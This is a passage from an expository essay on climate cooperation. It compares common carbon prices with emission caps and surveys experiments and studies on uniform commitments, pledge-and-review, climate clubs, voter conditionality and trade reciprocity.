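A common price is easier to agree on because the obvious way to share it out is for every country to charge the same. The economist Thomas Schelling called an outcome that stands out in this way a focal point. A cap on world emissions is also a single number, but no country can carry it out alone, so Cramton and colleagues call it an aspiration and not a commitment. Negotiators would still have to divide the cap into national quotas, and each tonne one country gained would be a tonne less for the others. Countries could sell any permits they didn't need, so each would have a financial reason to demand more. With a common price, each country keeps the revenue it collects.

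Gollier and Tirole reply that a quantity can be a common commitment too. Identical countries could vote on a limit on emissions per person, and they would choose the efficient level for the same reason they would choose the efficient price. A price has an advantage only when countries are unequal. In 2011, emissions were about 17 tonnes per person in the United States and 1.7 in India, so an equal limit per person would require enormous transfers of permits or money, which rich countries would refuse. An equal price requires a similar effort on each tonne. An agreement to limit AI development would also need a measure that different states would accept as equal treatment.

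A price is also less risky for a country whose emissions are hard to predict. Suppose a country expects to emit 100 million tonnes, and is choosing between a cap of 90 million and a price of $20 per tonne that it expects to have the same effect. Its emissions then head for 110 million, and the $20 price brings them down to 99 million. Under either policy, the country spends $110 million cutting its own emissions, which is $10 million more than it expected. Under the cap, it would also have to buy permits for the extra 9 million tonnes, at a cost of $180 million. Cramton and colleagues conclude that the unexpected emissions cost the country $190 million under a cap and only $10 million under a price.

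They add that US forecasters in 2000 expected China to emit 1.5 billion tonnes in 2010, but it emitted over 7 billion. This comparison seems to mix units. China was already emitting more than 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2000, so the forecast was probably in tonnes of carbon, each of which makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The forecast would then have been about 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, still far enough below actual emissions to make a cap expensive.

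The disadvantage of a price is that nobody knows in advance how much it will reduce emissions. This matters most when catastrophe begins at a known threshold, because the parties then need to control total emissions.

### Paying reluctant countries

To bring in countries that would lose from a common price, Cramton and colleagues propose a green fund. Each country would pay in

g × excess emissions × common price,

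where excess emissions are the amount by which a country's emissions exceed what they would be at the world average per person. A country below the average would receive money instead. If g is 0.1 and the price is $30, it would receive $3 for each tonne by which it fell below the average.

Negotiators would then need to agree only on g, instead of a separate payment for every country. Most poor countries would receive more as the price rose, giving them a reason to vote for a higher price. But if g were too large, rich countries would vote for a low price to limit what they paid. Cramton and colleagues would therefore leave the choice of g to countries with roughly average emissions, which would neither pay nor receive much.

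Such payments have to lead both sides to propose the efficient level. Suppose A pays the less keen B 2 for each unit of the common level. B now proposes 3 instead of 2.5, because a higher level brings it more money, and A proposes 3 instead of 3.5, because a higher level costs it more. They contribute 6 units in total, which is the efficient amount.

| | A gives | B gives | A's payoff | B's payoff |
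|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 4 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Minimum rule, no payment | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| A pays 2 for each unit of the common level | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| A also pays a fixed 8 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 26 |

The payment per unit gets B to propose the right level, but B would still do better by staying out. A larger payment per unit wouldn't help, because A would respond by proposing a lower level, and B could never get more than 24. Adding a fixed payment between 6 and 10 would leave both parties better off than without an agreement. A fund that pays only in proportion to the common price may therefore fail to attract the countries it most needs.

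Cramton and colleagues expect the payments from rich countries to be modest. If a carbon price of $20 a tonne cut India's two billion tonnes of emissions by 10%, it would cost India only about $2 billion a year, because the revenue would stay in the country. Gollier and Tirole doubt that rich countries would pay. They point out that four years after its creation, the UN's Green Climate Fund had attracted less than $10 billion in promises, although governments had spoken of $100 billion a year. They suggest that free permits could transfer money less visibly. Cramton and colleagues reply that voters notice permits too. Sales of Kyoto permits from the former Soviet bloc became so controversial that Japan publicly denied buying any.

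### Could a country cancel its own carbon price?

Joseph Stiglitz favours a common price that each country can implement through a tax, tradable permits or, if the results can be measured well enough, regulation. This flexibility may make it easier for governments to join but harder for their partners to judge whether they are complying. Stiglitz asks how to assess a country that combines a $70 price with strict regulations when the agreed price is $80. Inspectors could in principle estimate whether the regulations reduce emissions as much as another $10 would, but they would need a lot of information.

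Gollier and Tirole worry more about deliberate evasion. Most of the benefit of a country's carbon price goes to other countries, so its government has a reason to overlook polluters who don't pay, or to quietly refund those who do. Some refunds leave the incentive to pollute less intact. If a gasoline tax costs the average person $500 and everyone gets $500 back, people still save money by driving less. But a rebate that rises with the amount of fuel a person burns offsets the tax.

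Gollier and Tirole prefer a cap because inspectors can work out a country's emissions from the fuel it extracts, imports, exports and stores, without examining its tax system.

Cramton and colleagues would calculate a country's carbon price by dividing its total carbon revenue by its total emissions. They would count all fuel taxes, whatever their official purpose, so that governments couldn't gain by relabelling them. Bodies such as the International Monetary Fund could check the figures every year. A country that fell short of the agreed price could buy credits from one that had exceeded it.

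This method would detect uncollected taxes, because they reduce a country's revenue, but it might miss a tax break that the government gave a large polluter elsewhere in its budget. Inspectors would also need to know the country's emissions to calculate its price, so they would have to check everything a cap requires and the revenue as well. A common price may be easier to negotiate than a cap, but it is probably harder to verify.

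### Clubs and trade penalties

Countries that gain from a common commitment may gain more by leaving it. In the previous section's example of ten identical parties, each gets 50 when all ten give 10 units. If one leaves and the other nine choose the level that is best for them as a group, the nine give 9 units each, while the one that left gives 1 and gets 81.5. The nine could threaten to stop cooperating if anyone leaves, but carrying out the threat would give each of them 9.5 instead of 41.5, so it is hard to believe.

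With these payoffs, a coalition of two is stable, a coalition of three is barely stable, and larger ones are unstable. William Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox" in *Global Carbon Pricing* and proposes a climate club to overcome it. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. Many sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, but a modest tariff can benefit the members, which makes the threat more credible.

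Nordhaus simulated climate clubs with different carbon prices and with tariffs of up to 10% on non-members. Without a tariff, no country joined. At a carbon price of $25 or less, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. But at $100, even the highest tariffs achieved little more than countries would have achieved separately. Trade penalties may therefore sustain a moderate commitment but not an ambitious one, because the cost of joining eventually exceeds the cost of the tariff.

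The club would require changes to world trade rules, and Cramton and colleagues would rather start by making green-fund payments conditional on compliance. Gollier and Tirole support trade penalties, but want the World Trade Organization to decide on them so that governments can't use them as an excuse for protectionism.

In 2026 the world still has no common carbon price, and countries set their own targets under the 2015 Paris Agreement. The closest thing to a club penalty is the European Union's carbon border charge, which began to impose costs on importers in January 2026. It covers only certain goods, such as steel, cement and fertilizer, and depends on the emissions from producing them, whereas Nordhaus's tariff would apply to all imports. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad, which gives other governments some reason to introduce one. As Stiglitz observed of border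 taxes in general, a country without a carbon price in effect hands the revenue to its trading partners.

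## What happened when common commitments were tested?

The case for a common commitment rests on three predictions: parties will propose high levels when the lowest proposal binds everyone, they will agree on one number more easily than on several, and enough of them will join. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested all three on 500 people in Munich.

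### Three ways to negotiate

Participants in groups of four could invest tokens in a shared project. Each token returned 2.2 tokens to the group as a whole until the total reached 300, the efficient amount. The members had unequal stakes.

| Member | Starts with | Return on each token anyone invests | Payoff if all four invest 75 | Payoff from staying out while the other three invest 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
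| A | 200 | 0.4 | 245 | 296 |
| B | 120 | 0.4 | 165 | 216 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | 265 | 292 |
| D | 80 | 0.6 | 185 | 224 |

Everyone gains if all four invest 75, but A and B gain only 45 each, while C gains 165. Each would gain even more by staying out if the other three still invested.

Members first decided whether to take part in negotiations. Those who did had three minutes to exchange proposals by computer, and afterwards all four chose their investments. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three designs:

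- With individual commitments, each participant decided only how much they themselves would commit.
- With a complex common commitment, participants had to agree unanimously on a list of amounts, one for each of them.
- With a uniform common commitment, each participant proposed a minimum, and the lowest proposal bound them all.

In some groups the experimenters enforced the commitments, and in others anyone could break them without penalty. Another set of groups had enforced commitments and four identical members. Each person played five rounds under one design, with new partners every round.

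| | Individual | Complex common | Uniform common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal members, enforcement** | | | |
| Took part in negotiations | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Investment, as a share of the efficient amount | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| **Unequal members, no enforcement** | | | |
| Took part in negotiations | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| Investment | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| **Identical members, enforcement** | | | |
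| Took part in negotiations | 83% | 74% | 63% |
| Investment | 41% | 58% | 57% |

In groups with unequal members, the uniform rule clearly produced the most investment, whether or not the experimenters enforced it. The other two designs did not differ significantly from each other.

### Do people propose high levels?

With enforcement, people who negotiated individual commitments promised 48% of the efficient amount on average. Under the uniform rule, people committed to 89%, and to 96% when all four members took part. Under both designs, people could discuss what everyone should invest, so the difference is good evidence that they will aim higher when their proposal can also bind the others.

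However, this was an easy case for the uniform rule, because the members wanted almost the same minimum despite their unequal stakes. If all four took part, A and B would do best with a minimum of 85, and C and D with 75. In the previous section's example of a common carbon price, by contrast, the three countries wanted prices of $30, $60 and $180.

*The impact of burden sharing rules on the voluntary provision* (Kesternich, Lange and Sturm, 2014) found smaller gains from a common minimum. In the experiment, 332 students in Magdeburg played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Each token in the public good returned 0.7 to each of two "high-benefit" members and 0.3 to each of two "low-benefit" members. Nobody could opt out of the rules. The next table shows averages for the last five rounds.

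| Rule | Contribution | Low-benefit member's earnings | High-benefit member's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| Same minimum for everyone | 6.4 | 21.9 | 30.9 |
| Separate minimum for each type | 6.8 | 24.5 | 29.1 |
| Shares that equalize earnings | 9.9 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

In theory, selfish members of both types should have proposed a common minimum of 20. In fact both types proposed about 11 on average, and the lowest proposal in each group averaged only 4.9.

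The same minimum for everyone benefited only the high-benefit members. Under the most successful rule, these members were to give nine tokens for every one that a low-benefit member gave, until they had none left. They still earned about as much as under the equal minimum, because the group contributed more overall. This suggests that when parties benefit very unequally, a common formula may work better than an equal amount. Schmidt and Ockenfels also note that a proportional rule may suit some problems better.

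Differences in wealth cause a similar difficulty. *On the performance of rule-based contribution schemes under endowment heterogeneity* (Kesternich, Lange and Sturm, 2017) found that common rules achieved limited gains when chance decided who was rich. When people earned their starting money through effort, the rules did much better than voluntary contributions, but largely because voluntary contributions fell.

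### Is one number easier to agree on?

Under the complex design, only 43% of negotiations between unequal members ended in agreement. When participants did agree, they committed to 87% of the efficient amount, close to the 89% under the uniform rule. The complex design therefore did badly mainly because most of these negotiations failed. Lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since most participants said afterwards that they had not needed more.

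But under the uniform rule the lowest proposal took effect automatically, so a deadlock was impossible, whereas the complex design gave every participant a veto. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from negotiating a single number and how much from having a rule that settles disagreements. Testing a single number that requires unanimous approval would separate the two effects.

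The uniform rule's lead disappeared in groups with identical members. Equal investments were the obvious compromise for these groups, which should have made complex negotiations easier. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that the uniform rule led among unequal members mainly because they lacked such a focal point.

The figures support this only in part. Investment rose from 48% to 58% under the complex design but fell from 83% to 57% under the uniform design. Nearly three-quarters of the change in the gap between them therefore came from the uniform design doing worse, largely because fewer people took part. It isn't clear why participation fell so much. About half of the negotiations under the complex design still failed, even though the members were identical.

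Two parties may not need a common number. In Lippert and Tremewan (2021), *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, 310 people in Auckland played in pairs, with 12 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.75. In one version, each player pledged an amount, and the pledges took effect only if both players then accepted them. If either refused, each kept the original 12 tokens.

Players in this version contributed an average of 5.5 tokens, compared with 2.6 in the ordinary game. They reached agreement 70% of the time, and contributions did not decay over 20 rounds, even though partners changed every round. In theory, selfish players would pledge no more than 2 tokens.

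The right to reject a deal protects a generous player and puts pressure on a less generous one. Suppose one player pledges 12 and the other 6. Under the deal, the first would get 13.5 and the second 19.5. If the first player rejects it, they lose 1.5 and the other player loses 7.5.

The agreement rate fell to about half when each player's payoff from disagreement was randomly either 6 or 18. Some of the failures to agree made sense, because two players who would each get 18 without a deal could not both gain from one. Average payoffs were still about 10% higher than in the ordinary game, as they were when the disagreement payoff was fixed at 12.

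These results suggest that individual commitments failed in Munich partly because they were unconditional. Participants there could not withdraw a pledge after seeing that the others had offered too little. The uniform rule's advantage may therefore come partly from making each commitment depend on the others, which conditional pledges can also do.

### What if nobody enforces the agreement?

Even without enforcement, investment under the uniform rule in Munich reached 52% of the efficient amount, slightly more than the other two designs achieved with enforcement. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that many people dislike breaking promises, even when they would gain from doing so.

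However, people broke many of their promises when nobody enforced them. Under individual commitments, they promised 65% of the efficient amount without enforcement and 40% with it, but they invested less without enforcement. Under the uniform rule, they promised 78% without enforcement and invested 52%.

Enforcement raised investment by 31 percentage points under the uniform rule, compared with 11 for individual commitments and 14 for complex ones. Enforcement has a larger effect when the agreement is ambitious, and the individual commitments were too low for it to raise investment much.

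Where formal enforcement is impossible, parties might still respond to criticism. The Paris Agreement relies partly on this by having countries review each other's progress towards their targets. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this kind of review on 195 students in Magdeburg.

The researchers used a version of their earlier game with an uncertain threshold, this time in groups of five. Each player had five cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50 chips, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Players first chose a group target, then announced individual pledges, and finally contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

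In some groups, players also graded each other on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They did this before contributing, between the two stages, or at the end. In every version, average pledges were below the target and average contributions were below the pledges.

Review raised targets and pledges more reliably than contributions. The largest effect on contributions came from grading at the end, which could influence behaviour only because players knew it was coming. With end grading, contributions were 19% higher than without review, and the average risk of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. With only ten groups in each of these versions, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

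Free riders did more than review to determine the outcome. Of the 39 groups, 11 had a better than even chance of avoiding catastrophe, and only one of these contained anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that made catastrophe certain had an average of 1.7 such players. Other members cut their contributions after seeing how little the free riders had given. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review was harmful, but they recommend combining it with other measures.

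### A simulated climate summit

The closest thing to a replication of the Munich experiment used much more realistic negotiations. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, worked with student clubs that simulate UN meetings. They held day-long conferences at six universities in Germany and Switzerland. (Schmidt is an author of both studies.)

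Each conference had two committees of ten delegates, who represented nine countries and the European Union. The delegates had spent an average of nearly eight hours preparing. One committee agreed on a non-binding goal for world emissions, and each country that supported the resolution then set its own binding target. The other negotiated a single carbon price that would bind every country that supported it. A resolution needed at least five votes to pass, and the researchers assumed that emissions would rise by 40% in countries that voted against it.

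| | Individual targets | Common carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Average emission cut, 2030–2050 | About 5% | About 20% |
| Countries supporting the resolution | 80% | 93% |

The evidence for deeper cuts is fairly weak. Averaged over 2030, 2040 and 2050, the difference between the committees was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). It was significant for 2050 alone, when the common price produced its largest cuts. In 2030, emissions were about 8% above their 2010 level under both designs. Six pairs of committees are too few to measure anything but a large effect reliably.

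The committees announced similar goals for world emissions, but the committees that used individual targets fell well short. Under individual targets, delegates for the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia promised larger cuts than the common price required, while delegates for China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States promised smaller ones. A common price therefore helped by getting larger cuts from reluctant countries. It might have achieved more if the rules had counted the voluntary cuts that some delegates wanted to make beyond the common level.

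Hofmann and colleagues had expected fewer countries to support a common price than individual targets, but found the opposite. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia promised to vote for the common price if the others kept it low. The researchers thought that the other countries would probably have chosen much higher prices without these two, especially for 2030, so support was wide partly because the price was low.

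Another possible reason is that the instructions for the common-price committees mentioned a border charge to penalize countries that stayed out. The committees with individual targets had no such charge, so the experiment can't show whether countries would support a common price as widely without one.

### Who joins when they can stay out?

In Munich, 82% of people joined under the enforced uniform rule, even though each could have earned more by staying out while the others joined. This is encouraging, but participation across the three enforced designs fell by about two percentage points a round, and five rounds may be too few to show where participation would settle.

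Larger groups have had less success. *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014) reports the final version of the coalition experiment mentioned earlier, in which 500 students played ten rounds in fixed groups of ten. The benefits were linear, but each additional unit cost its giver more than the last. A selfish player would give 5 units, while the efficient amount was 50 each.

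| Rule | Average number who joined | Average contribution of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 12.3 |
| Members give what is best for the coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members give half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| The lowest proposal binds members | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| The lowest proposal binds everyone | 10 (compulsory) | 22.1 |

Halving the obligation did not attract more members, though in theory easier terms should have. People were more willing to join when they could influence the terms after seeing who else had joined. A member who faced many free riders could then propose a low minimum.

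This protection weakened the agreements. Larger coalitions set minimums further below the level that would have been best for their members. People were also less likely to join after a round with a high minimum. When everyone had to take part, some groups gradually reached the efficient level, while others stayed below it because a few members kept making low proposals.

Group size alone may not explain the lower participation in Magdeburg. Munich participants could revise their proposals for three minutes and saw what each proposal would pay, whereas those in Magdeburg made a single proposal without seeing the others'. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that the number of parties could change how well each design works.

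Replacing the lowest proposal with a vote may not solve the problem. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity, qualified majorities and simple majorities. The voting rule affected how many people joined and how much they committed to, but did not significantly change overall welfare.

The prediction about joining has the weakest support of the three. Most people joined in small groups, but only about half did in groups of ten, and the high support at the simulated summits may have depended on the border charge. Schmidt and Ockenfels favour starting with a climate club of major economies, because some of the world's nearly 200 countries would always propose very little.

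Real negotiators would also have to choose the design themselves, whereas in Munich the experimenters chose it for the participants. In *Voting for Burden Sharing Rules in Public Goods Games*, Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm (2014) let groups vote on how to divide a common total. But all three options set that total at the lowest proposal, so the vote can't show whether people would choose a common commitment over individual ones.

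## Do findings about individuals carry over to states?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people, usually students, who decided for themselves and played for small sums. A state differs from such a person in at least four ways. It decides through groups and institutions. Its policies make some of its citizens better off and others worse off, and it has to keep those policies going for decades. And if another state breaks a promise to it, no higher court can force that state to pay.

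### Forests in Ethiopia

There is little point in applying contribution tables to states unless the tables predict how individuals behave outside the laboratory. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, tested whether they do on 49 groups in Ethiopia that each manage a shared forest. A member gains by taking more from the forest than the rules allow, while the whole group bears the damage.

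Group members filled in a table like the one used in Zurich, for a game with one partner. The researchers then counted the young trees in each group's forest to assess how well it was regenerating. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests. Much of the difference arose because conditional cooperators gave up time to patrol the forest and catch rule-breakers.

Cooperative people may have produced the healthy forests, but living beside a well-run forest could also make people more cooperative. A follow-up, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, tried to rule out such differences between the groups. It found that forests were in the best condition where groups had both formal rules and cooperative values, and that groups with only one of the two had no similar success.

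Leaders mattered too. In *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups* (2015), Michael Kosfeld and Devesh Rustagi let the groups' real leaders punish players in an experiment. Groups whose leaders used punishment to promote equality and efficiency had better forests, while those whose leaders punished indiscriminately had worse ones.

This is good evidence that conditional cooperation matters outside the laboratory. But the villagers worked in the same forest and could watch each other, which rival states usually can't do.

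### Groups, representatives and officials

Groups tend to compete harder than individuals. Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons of the two in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), all from games in which players had reasons both to cooperate and to compete. They attribute the difference to groups' greater greed, or temptation to exploit an opponent, and their greater fear of being exploited. The difference was larger when the conflict of interest was severe and when group members had to reach a single joint decision, as a government does. It was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent reciprocate, which is encouraging for matching.

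Repetition can remove or reverse the gap in cooperation between groups and individuals. In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games* (2016), John Kagel and Peter McGee found that two-person teams began by cooperating less than individuals but soon cooperated more. In *Individual versus Group Choices of Repeated Game Strategies* (2019), Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui studied an open-ended version with accidental defections and found that groups and individuals cooperated about equally often, and that groups made more use of tit for tat and forgiving strategies. Since states deal with each other for decades, these results are probably a better guide to their behavior than results from one-off games.

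States also negotiate through representatives, and the choice of representative can affect the outcome. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, groups elected representatives to play a game in which everyone risked losing their money if total contributions were too low. Voters favoured selfish players, who held back their contributions until fairer players on the other side made up most of the shortfall. The groups avoided disaster more often than this might suggest, but the selfish representatives and their voters gained the most.

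In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 people from policy and business, with an average of 21 years' experience, play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. These elites were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers, and the most experienced demanded the most. Real negotiators may therefore be even less willing than the participants in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment to accept an agreement that lets others do less than their share.

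On other questions, elites seem to respond much like everyone else. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences. Using students as subjects is therefore probably a smaller problem than leaving out institutions. The officials in these experiments answered for themselves, whereas a diplomat follows instructions from a government that has to satisfy voters and industries.

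### Do voters want their country to match others?

Conditional pledges are common in climate diplomacy. In 2010, the European Union offered to raise its planned emission cut from 20% to 30% if other countries also acted. Such an offer is more believable if voters would support both the larger cut when others act and the smaller one when they don't.

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found little sign that voters think this way. They first analysed existing surveys from 26 countries. In the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79% of people wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less, while 21% wanted to do no more than others. In a second set of 16 countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement, and 8% wanted it to act only if they did. People who expected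 action to raise energy prices were no less willing to act alone.

Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what their country should do if most other countries increased, maintained or cut their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large decrease. The average was 53 if other countries kept their use the same, 64 if they cut it a little and over 70 if they cut it a lot. But average support for American cuts did not fall if other countries increased their use.

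Only 23% of these respondents consistently moved in the same direction as other countries, while 55% never changed their answer and 5% consistently moved the opposite way. In laboratory experiments, about half or more of participants are conditional cooperators. The comparison is rough, because the survey respondents had no money at stake and many may have been expressing concern about the climate. The sample also leaned towards Democrats, though Republicans were slightly more likely to follow others.

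Later studies have come down on both sides:

- Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019), in *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*, surveyed about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States. Learning that other countries had failed to cut their emissions did not undermine their support.
- Stroik, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of reciprocity on public opinion of international climate treaties*, asked Americans and Chinese whether they would sign a climate treaty if the other country did or didn't. They found conditional cooperators among American adults but almost none among students or Chinese respondents.
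- Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. Support was 53% if their country acted alone and 59% if other major economies did the same.
- *Climate Change Policy Preferences and Foreign State Behavior* reports experiments on 3,464 people in Switzerland. When important emitters missed their targets, support fell sharply, both for stronger Swiss targets and for meeting the existing ones.

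The surveys disagree partly because they ask about different things. Someone can want their country to act whatever other countries do and still find a particular tax easier to accept if foreigners pay one too. A six-percentage-point difference is small, but it could turn a doubtful majority into a secure one. In Bechtel and colleagues' survey, the difference almost vanished when respondents read that the tax would prevent only a little of the damage, so voters may care about joint action mainly when they think it will work. The Swiss respondents were reacting to broken commitments, which may offend people more than inaction by a country that never promised anything.

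None of these surveys tested a "we will if you will" offer. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) tested such offers with over 10,000 people in major emitting countries. Conditional pledges from abroad did not make people want larger cuts at home, but unconditional pledges did, slightly, if they went further than the respondent had already wanted to go. Most people wanted their own country to attach conditions only to the last part of an already ambitious pledge. This suggests that conditional pledges may not win over foreign voters, although they could still influence a foreign government.

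### Who pays at home?

Governments don't simply carry out the average voter's wishes. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that domestic conflict over who pays explains climate policy better than free riding between countries does. They found neither of the patterns they would expect if free riding were the main obstacle: governments making their efforts depend on each other's, and governments doing little without a treaty to restrain free riders.

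States' climate policies have not always followed what other states did. Finland, Norway and Sweden introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before any global climate treaty existed. When the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the European Union ratified it anyway and opened a carbon market in 2005. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after a party that had campaigned against it won an election. Other countries' climate efforts had hardly changed in those two years.

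For example, suppose a climate policy would benefit most of a country by 30 and cost its coal regions 20. The policy fails if the coal regions can block it and passes if they can't, regardless of what rival countries do. In both cases, coal companies may complain about foreign free riders, because that sounds better than defending their profits. An offer from abroad to match the policy will achieve little unless it weakens the opponents or strengthens the supporters.

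Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action predict neither reciprocity nor inaction, so the absence of both is not evidence for or against free riding. Two earlier examples illustrate this. In the two-party example, each party gives less if the other gives more. In the example of ten identical parties, each gives 1 unit whatever the others do. An observer who saw ten parties acting unconditionally might conclude that free riding was not a problem, although all ten would be far better off if each gave 10 units.

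This reply defends the theory but makes it harder to test. If free riders may either cut back when others act or not react at all, we can't detect free riding just by watching how states respond to each other. We would also have to know how much each state would do if it took the benefits to others into account. Aklin and Mildenberger maintain in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023) that the evidence for free riding is still missing.

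Later statistical studies suggest that countries do respond to what others do, though not in the way a free-rider model predicts. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, analysed climate laws in 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024. When other countries passed twice as many laws in one year, a country was about 19 percentage points more likely to pass one in the next. The calculation accounts for each country's own upward trend, but a shared cause, such as cheaper solar panels, could still explain part of the link.

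Melnick also looked at American presidential elections and found that a country's chance of passing a climate law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points after Joe Biden's victory in 2020 and did not change significantly after Donald Trump's in 2016. If countries cut back when others do more, they should have passed fewer laws after Biden's victory and more after Trump's. The 2020 estimate is weaker evidence than it looks because it draws on about four years of data on either side of the election, a period that includes the pandemic and a major climate summit.

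In Melnick's account, governments learn from each other. If one country invests heavily in clean energy, others may infer that the investment is worthwhile and follow. They also have some incentive to leave the work to the first country, so they follow only if what they learn is encouraging enough to outweigh that incentive. In laboratory experiments, better-informed leaders attracted followers through the same mechanism.

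*From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) finds a pattern closer to conditional cooperation. Countries set stronger climate targets in 2021 if their closest political partners had set strong ones under the Paris Agreement. Rowan also suggests that foreign action can affect the conflict at home, because industries worried about foreign competition have less to fear when their competitors' governments commit to act too. On this view, the domestic and international explanations are compatible.

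However, countries can match each other's targets and laws more easily than their emission cuts. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares countries that took on commitments under Kyoto and Paris with similar countries that didn't, and finds no detectable effect on emissions.

### Promises that have to outlast governments

A participant in an experiment makes a promise and keeps or breaks it within the hour, but a government that promises something for 2050 relies on successors who may have opposed the promise. If each new government has an 80% chance of keeping a policy, the policy has about a one-in-three chance of surviving five changes of government.

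The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. Trump signed an order to leave again on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Perry World House's *Climate Cooperation in Transition* (2025) describes the resulting gap in leadership and finance. Outlook Business' *Public Support for Climate Pact Intact in US Despite Trump Pull-out* covers a study that found American support for the agreement had not fallen, so voters had not obviously demanded the change.

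Long time spans can also make cooperation more durable. Tingley and Tomz point out that a country that has replaced coal with solar power is unlikely to respond to another country's cheating by tearing down its solar panels. This protects the progress already made, but it also makes tit for tat slow and clumsy, because the country could punish the cheat only by building more coal plants in future or letting emissions rise elsewhere.

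Without a court, states have to enforce their promises in other ways. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models two countries that offer to match each other's emission cuts. If only one of them could go back on its offer, that country would still do better to keep its offer, because the other could respond by cutting its own emissions less. But if both could go back on their offers, neither offer would be credible.

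Some pressure can come from a country's own citizens. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) found that Americans were much more supportive of emission controls in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its targets were voluntary. Other countries can also link the promise to something else they control, such as trade. Tingley and Tomz found that many people would support economic sanctions against polluters, especially those violating a treaty, but few wanted their own country to retaliate by polluting more.

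### Why matching worked for tariffs

Trade is the best example of states matching each other's concessions on a large scale. From 1934, an American law allowed the president to cut tariffs in exchange for cuts abroad. In 1947, 23 countries extended this kind of bargaining through the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which later became part of the World Trade Organization. Chad Bown and Douglas Irwin estimate in *The GATT's Starting Point* (2015) that tariffs averaged about 22% when the talks began. By the end of the century, rich countries' tariffs on industrial goods averaged less than 5%.

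Reciprocity also changed domestic politics. A government that cuts tariffs unilaterally angers the industries it had protected, while the consumers who gain are too scattered to organize. When the cut opens a foreign market in return, exporters have a reason to lobby for it.

A country can deny one partner access to its market while keeping it open to others. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* calls this club reciprocity. Under collective reciprocity, countries can punish a country that cheats only by providing less of a good that everyone shares.

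To see the difference in the ten-party example, suppose all ten countries have agreed to give 10 units each, and A drops to 1. The others can retaliate only by dropping to 1 as well. Now suppose A has a separate tariff deal with each of the other nine. Each government counts its own tariff cut as a political loss of 3 and its partner's cut as a gain of 5. A then breaks its deal with B.

| | Shared good: A's payoff | Shared good: payoff of each other country | Tariff deal: A's payoff | Tariff deal: B's payoff |
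|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 50 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| A cheats, nobody retaliates | 90.5 | 41 | 5 | −3 |
| A cheats, the others (or B) retaliate | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |

When the good is shared, each of the nine countries loses 31.5 if they retaliate, so A may not believe the threat. In the tariff deal, B gains 3 by retaliating, and A's deals with the other eight countries continue.

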